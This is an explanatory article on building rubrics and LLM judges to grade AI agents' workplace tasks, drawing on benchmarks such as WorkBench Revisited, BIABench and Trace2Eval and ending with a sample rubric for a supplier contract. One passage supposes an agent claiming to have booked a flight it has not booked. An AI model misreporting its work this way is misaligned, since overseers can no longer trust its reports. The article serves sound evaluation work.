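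The researchers also tried other judges. Stronger models were generally stricter, and capable judges ranked the best and worst agents in roughly the same places but differed on those in the middle. A company that changes its judge should therefore regrade old work before comparing scores.

### What outsiders can't check

Zhong and colleagues have withheld the tasks because they contain internal conversations, attachments and business documents. The published examples hide names, links and amounts. Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't read the spreadsheets to see whether 0.66 was a fair score, look for requirements the rubrics missed, or find out why people and the judge disagreed about the slides. They can't run a newer judge on the same work either.

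Invented companies avoid this problem. Anyone can inspect their data, and the answers are exact because the researchers decided in advance which proposal the customer signed or which rule applies. In a real company, nobody has set the answers in advance. Xu and colleagues describe work as more "open" when an agent must discover the rules during the task instead of receiving them at the start. The person who writes a rubric for a real company also has to discover the rules and may get them wrong.

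Outside auditors would have the same difficulty with the contract task. They could confirm that the judge looked for the finance director's name and correctly reported whether it was there. But to confirm that the finance director was the right person, they would need the current policy, evidence that it was in force, and someone at the company who could tell them about the deputy.

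## Finding a middle level of detail

A rubric doesn't need the same level of detail throughout. In the contract task, a short program can check whether the agent emailed the supplier, an LLM judge can check whether the recommendation names someone with the authority to approve the contract, and a buyer can decide whether renewing is wise. A middle level of detail can therefore be a mix of methods:

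| Method | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Code check | The answer is a fixed value, or the state of a system after the run | Someone writes the check and an answer key, and corrects both |
| Yes/no criterion | The judge can point to the evidence, but the wording can vary | Expert time to write it, and a judge call for each piece of work |
| Anchored scale | Quality comes in degrees that the company can describe | Longer descriptions, and calibration against human scores |
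| Human review | Experts disagree, or nobody can list what matters in advance | Expert time on every piece of work, or on a sample |

### Code for facts and system states

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) shows that code can grade office tasks without a judge. The benchmark gives agents 690 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records, in a simulated workplace with five databases. After each task, code compares the databases with the correct final state, so an agent can pass by any route, even if it makes mistakes and corrects them along the way. The comparison also catches harmful actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks and caused unintended harm in 1.9%.

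The answer key can still be wrong, and code that grades against it then repeats the mistake every time. Some of the original prompts said "more than" when the answer key was written for "less than". Another task told the agent to move a meeting back by two hours, which would have broken the prompt's rule that no meeting ends after 6pm, so an agent that correctly refused failed the task. When Styles and Miller corrected such problems, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change to the model.

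An answer key can also rest on an unstated choice between two reasonable readings of a task. In one task, the agent must book a meeting with Dmitri if he has overdue work. He has two unfinished tasks due today. The key doesn't count them as overdue, so an agent that books the meeting fails. That is the literal reading, but some managers would want the meeting.

Checking the final state of the databases can't grade an answer that doesn't change them, and most of the contract task is like that. Code can confirm that the agent didn't accept the supplier's terms. If the agent also fills in a short form, code can compare the notice deadline on the form with the date an employee took from the contract, but a reader has to grade the rest of the task.

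### Criteria about the work and checks on the result

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) combines code with yes/no criteria. Agents analyse microscope images from published biology studies, for example by counting cells or tracking bacteria. Code scores the results, mostly by comparing them with those of the original study. Separately, an LLM judge that can read images applies 49 to 75 yes/no criteria to how the agent worked, such as whether it measured the original images rather than contrast-enhanced copies.

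The judge and an expert biologist agreed on 87% of the 922 verdicts that both gave, with a kappa of 0.67. But scores for the process correlated only weakly with scores for the correctness of the results. The correlation was 0.29 across 282 runs, and 0.09 without the runs whose results were almost worthless.

Mistakes by the judge don't explain this, because when the expert applied the same criteria to 20 runs, the process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the results. Five of those runs scored below 0.1 for their results, yet their process scores, based on the expert's verdicts, were between 0.74 and 0.82. With only 20 runs, the true correlation could be moderately positive. Giving more weight to the most important criteria didn't help either. Pan and colleagues conclude that their rubric measures whether an agent worked and reported professionally, which nearly every agent did.

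A long list of sensible, observable criteria can therefore miss whether the work is correct. A company that can check the result directly should do so. In a similar case, Starace and colleagues released a cheaper version of PaperBench that keeps only the criteria graded by reading the agent's code. Grading costs fell from $66 to about $10 per paper, but o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

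### Context without more criteria

A judge sometimes needs more information rather than more criteria. In PaperBench, for example, Starace and colleagues gave reference notes only to the judge.

The company could do the same for its contracts. A note might give the approval limit in the current policy and explain that the finance director's deputy may sign when the director is away. The criterion could then be "It names someone with the authority to approve the contract", which applies to any contract and doesn't wrongly rule out the deputy. When the limit changes, the company updates one note. The agent must not see notes that contain answers. Extra context can also make a judge less accurate. In Im's study, the policy document made the strongest judge fail most of the good conversations.

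A company can also give the judge worked examples. In the essay experiment by Huynh and colleagues, examples and background on the assignment helped one judge considerably on one writing prompt and had less effect elsewhere. Examples are easy to try if the company has kept old recommendations that its buyers accepted or rejected. Close calls are probably the most useful, since they show how good a recommendation must be for the company to accept it.

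A "cannot assess" verdict shows when context is missing. In BIABench, the judge can answer "unknown" if it gives one of four reasons: no relevant evidence, ambiguous evidence, an unclear criterion or an unreadable image. The instructions forbid the judge to use "unknown" as a safe default. The process score leaves out criteria marked "unknown", and Pan and colleagues report the number of them separately.

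The judge abstained on 20% of the 1,273 items in the 20 runs, and the expert skipped 15%. The expert could decide 63% of the items the judge abstained on, probably because the expert opened files that the software hadn't shown the judge. Rewording the criteria wouldn't have helped the judge decide those items.

Leaving out abstentions also made the work look slightly better than it was. In the published counts, the expert failed 27% of the items that both graders decided, but 41% of those that only the expert could decide. Including the second group lowers the expert's pass rate from 73% to 71%.

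Frequent abstentions can also show that a criterion doesn't fit a task. The expert skipped 13 of the rubric's 105 criteria in at least half of the runs where they appeared. One, whether the agent had respected the user's restrictions on tools, appeared even when the user hadn't set any. Pan and colleagues suggest removing such criteria from the tasks they don't fit.

### Adding detail where the judge disagrees with people

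Anchored scales usually need calibration, because a judge and an expert can read "minor defect" differently. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, describe a way to add detail where these differences appear. Their benchmark has 129 tasks, which they reconstructed from real requests to coding agents. Experts chose 11 dimensions of quality, from whether the program runs to how hard it would be to repair, and set the weights. Each dimension has a scale from 0 to 2. The calibration has four steps:

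1. Two developers grade the same programs independently and write down their reasons. The researchers clarify the score descriptions and repeat this until the developers agree closely.
2. A third person reads both sets of grades and reasons, inspects each program and sets the reference grades.
3. An LLM judge grades the programs using the human score descriptions. At first, its grades don't match the reference closely enough.
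4. The researchers revise the judge's instructions over several rounds, keeping the dimensions, weights and reference grades fixed.

The revised instructions specify what evidence to inspect, how serious a defect must be for each grade, and which dimension it belongs to, so that the judge doesn't penalise it twice. To grade robustness, for example, the judge has to check whether the program handles an error properly after catching it or silently ignores it. The developers can rely on experience to decide whether a defect matters, so they work from shorter descriptions of the same dimensions.

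Keeping the dimensions and reference grades fixed is important. Otherwise, the researchers could raise agreement by dropping whatever the judge grades badly.

After calibration, the judge agreed with the reference on 93.0% of decisions about whether a program deserved more than a zero on a dimension, compared with 92.9% for human graders. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is. The description of the calibration doesn't mention holding back any programs for a final test, and instructions tuned on one set of programs may work less well on others. The measure also ignores the difference between a 1 and a 2 and doesn't correct for chance agreement. Shi and colleagues report that exact agreement matched or exceeded the human level only on some dimensions.

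A company can test for this by holding back some graded work. If its buyers have graded 60 recommendations, it could use 40 to revise the judge's instructions and then test them once on the other 20. If it revises the instructions again because of that test, it needs new graded recommendations for the next test.

### Letting a model write criteria for each case

Calibration takes expert time, so several groups have tried to automate the writing of detailed criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, propose a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which works as follows:

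1. A language model reads the task and eight sample answers, then drafts yes/no criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. Two filters remove bad criteria. One discards any criterion that favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from a stronger model, GPT-4o. The other discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
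4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights so that criteria that tend to give the same verdicts don't count several times over.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, this raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

The theory behind the method concerns a judge that picks the better of two answers. Let $\mu_k$ measure how strongly criterion $k$ tends to favour the better answer, and let the matrix $\Sigma$ describe how large the criteria's errors are and how much they coincide. With weights $w$, an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong answer falls as this ratio rises:

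$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Suppose a rubric adds up the scores from five equally useful criteria with independent errors, and someone adds five irrelevant criteria with independent errors of the same size. If all ten have equal weight, the expected gap in total score between better and worse answers stays the same, but the variance of the error doubles. Adding criteria helps only if they tend to give better answers higher scores and their errors don't mostly overlap.

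Shen and colleagues tested the method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and on 10,200 human preferences between chatbots' answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the judge picked the right answer.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human preferences | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
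| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the task and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the task alone did much worse than no criteria. Sample answers made the largest difference, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 23.9 points. Splitting and filtering added another 3.2 points, or about 11 pairs. They helped GPT-4o more with human preferences, adding 6.5 points. This suggests that a company should read some real recommendations before it writes criteria for them.

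Some of the gain may come from the sample answers themselves, since the judge without criteria didn't benefit from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than either judge, wrote half of them, and many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer that its samples could reveal.

The method also selects criteria that separate one answer from another, which isn't always what a company needs. If all eight sample recommendations named the right approver, the model would split the criterion about approvers for being too easy. The company would still want to keep it, because a wrong approver in a later recommendation could be serious. The first filter treats the stronger model's answer as better on every criterion, so it could also throw out a useful one, such as "It is short enough for the finance director to read", if the stronger model tends to write too much.

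Google offers case-specific criteria as a commercial product. Its "adaptive rubrics" feature generates pass/fail tests for each test case, using the case itself, the developer's instructions to the agent and the descriptions of the agent's tools. It then grades the agent's trajectory on each test and gives a reason for each verdict. Developers can review the tests, reuse them for other agents, steer them with written guidelines and add their own checks in code.

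This account comes from the vendor and includes no figures on how well the verdicts agree with human judgments. It also doesn't list sample answers among the inputs. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, criteria written without samples made judges worse, but the instructions and tool descriptions may make up for the missing samples. One of Google's standard measures grades success partly from confirmations in the agent's own replies, so it might pass an agent that claims to have booked a flight but hasn't.

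Generated criteria can save a company a lot of typing, but someone who knows its unwritten rules still has to review them.

### Whether better judges need less detail

Starace and colleagues suggest that a rubric can divide a task less finely when the judge is more reliable. If so, companies could spend less time writing criteria as models improve. The researchers left this question for others to study.

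A direct test would have a weak judge and a strong judge each grade the same work with a broad rubric and a detailed one, then compare all four sets of verdicts with those of experts. Suppose the detailed rubric raises the weak judge's kappa from 0.40 to 0.60. An increase from only 0.65 to 0.68 for the strong judge would support the suggestion, while an increase from 0.65 to 0.85 would count against it.

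Comparing judges on a single rubric can't show how detailed the criteria should be. In BIABench, for example, Claude Opus 5 agreed with the expert about as well as the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did, but both used the same criteria. More criteria don't always help weak judges. In *Time to REFLECT*, general rubric dimensions made the weaker judges worse at spotting faults in an agent's reasoning.

How much detail to include probably depends on what it is for. In the rubrics by Starace and colleagues, some detail breaks up a task too complex to grade at once, and some records what the papers' authors consider important. A better judge needs less help with complexity. It might find the current purchasing policy by itself and link it to the approver named in the recommendation. But someone still has to record that buyers accept a single quote for small contracts, and how much a €900 mistake matters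 to the finance director, because the judge can't infer either.

Better judges should therefore need fewer criteria that guide them through the evidence, but they should still need criteria and notes that state the company's choices. This prediction would be wrong if a strong judge given only a broad criterion agreed with the company's buyers as often as one also given the company's unwritten rules.

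### When to stop dividing a criterion

None of these studies tests a general rule for how far to divide a criterion, but together their results suggest dividing it as long as informed graders disagree about what it means. They also suggest stopping when graders disagree only on professional judgment, or when the parts no longer add up to the quality the company wants.

"Informed" means the graders have the same documents and notes. To find out why graders disagree, the company could have two or three buyers grade ten old recommendations and, for each verdict, write down what they thought the criterion required and what evidence they used.

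| What the buyers' explanations show | What to do |
|---|---|
| They thought the criterion required different things | Split it, or define the unclear word |
| They relied on different documents or unwritten rules | Add a note for the judge |
| They looked for the same thing, but one demanded more of it | Set a threshold, if the company has one |
| They agree on the requirement and the facts, but weigh the facts differently | Stop, and leave the decision to a person |

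The second part of the rule keeps the company from splitting its criteria too finely. If a criterion such as "It cites at least five invoices" is clear but doesn't catch the double charge, the company should go back to a broader one, such as "It reports any charge that the contract doesn't support".

Agreement about meaning won't reveal such problems, so the company also needs a buyer's overall verdict. Ten recommendations may be too few to expose a rare misunderstanding.

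### A rubric for the supplier contract

The company starts with the criterion "The recommendation is sound and follows company policy." Its buyers might find that "follows company policy" covers both approval and price comparisons, so they split it. "Sound" covers past charges, the terms of the new contract and the quality of the reasoning, so they split that too. They still disagree about when to renew and when to invite new bids, so they leave that decision to a person. Two checks run by code complete the rubric.

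| | Criterion | Method | Note for this contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sent nothing to the supplier and approved nothing in the purchasing system. | Code | None |
| 2 | The notice deadline, price and length in the agent's summary form are correct. | Code | An employee enters the correct values |
| 3 | It names someone with the authority to approve the contract. | Yes/no | The limit is €50,000, so this is the finance director, or the deputy if the director is away |
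| 4 | It compares the price with a quote less than three months old. | Yes/no | One quote is enough for a contract of this size |
| 5 | It reports any charge that the contract doesn't support. | Yes/no | The supplier billed a €900 delivery twice |
| 6 | It reports any term in the draft that could raise the cost later. | Yes/no | The price can rise by 15% after three months |
| 7 | Its reasons support its advice. | Scale from 0 to 2 | The project ends in March |
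| 8 | The advice is good enough to act on. | Buyer | The buyer gives a reason for any rejection |

Criterion 7 needs a description for each score:

- **0:** The advice conflicts with facts that the recommendation itself reports.
- **1:** The reasons fit the advice but leave out a fact that could change it.
- **2:** The recommendation deals with the facts that could change the advice and explains why the advice still holds.

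A recommendation to renew for a full year would get a 1 if it didn't mention that the project ends in March, even if its other reasons were good.

The judge decides each of criteria 3 to 7 in a separate prompt. It can also answer "cannot assess", but it has to say what is missing, and a person then decides. The notes for criteria 5 and 6 list known problems, so the judge's instructions should make clear that a recommendation may also report others.

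A recommendation must meet the first three criteria, because good reasoning can't make up for a wrong approver or a missed deadline. The judge decides only one of the three, and code checks the other two. If the judge is right 95% of the time and the code checks are correct, about 5% of flawless recommendations will fail this stage by mistake, compared with nearly two thirds when there were 20 criteria that all had to pass.

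The company doesn't combine the remaining results into an average. The buyer grades criterion 8 before seeing the judge's verdicts, so that they don't influence the decision, and then compares the two. If the buyer doesn't have time to review every recommendation, they can read a random sample and any that failed one of the first three criteria.

For the next contract, the company can keep the wording of the criteria and replace the notes and the correct values for the form. That still takes someone who knows the contract, but it is much less work than writing a new rubric. But a general criterion with a specific note may not work as well as a specific criterion, so the company should compare them on recommendations it has set aside for testing.

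The recommendation that divided the three judges earlier used a ten-month-old quote and missed a double charge, so it fails criteria 4 and 5 of this rubric however a judge interprets "sound". The buyer can still decide that renewing is right, and ask for a new quote and a €900 refund before the finance director signs.
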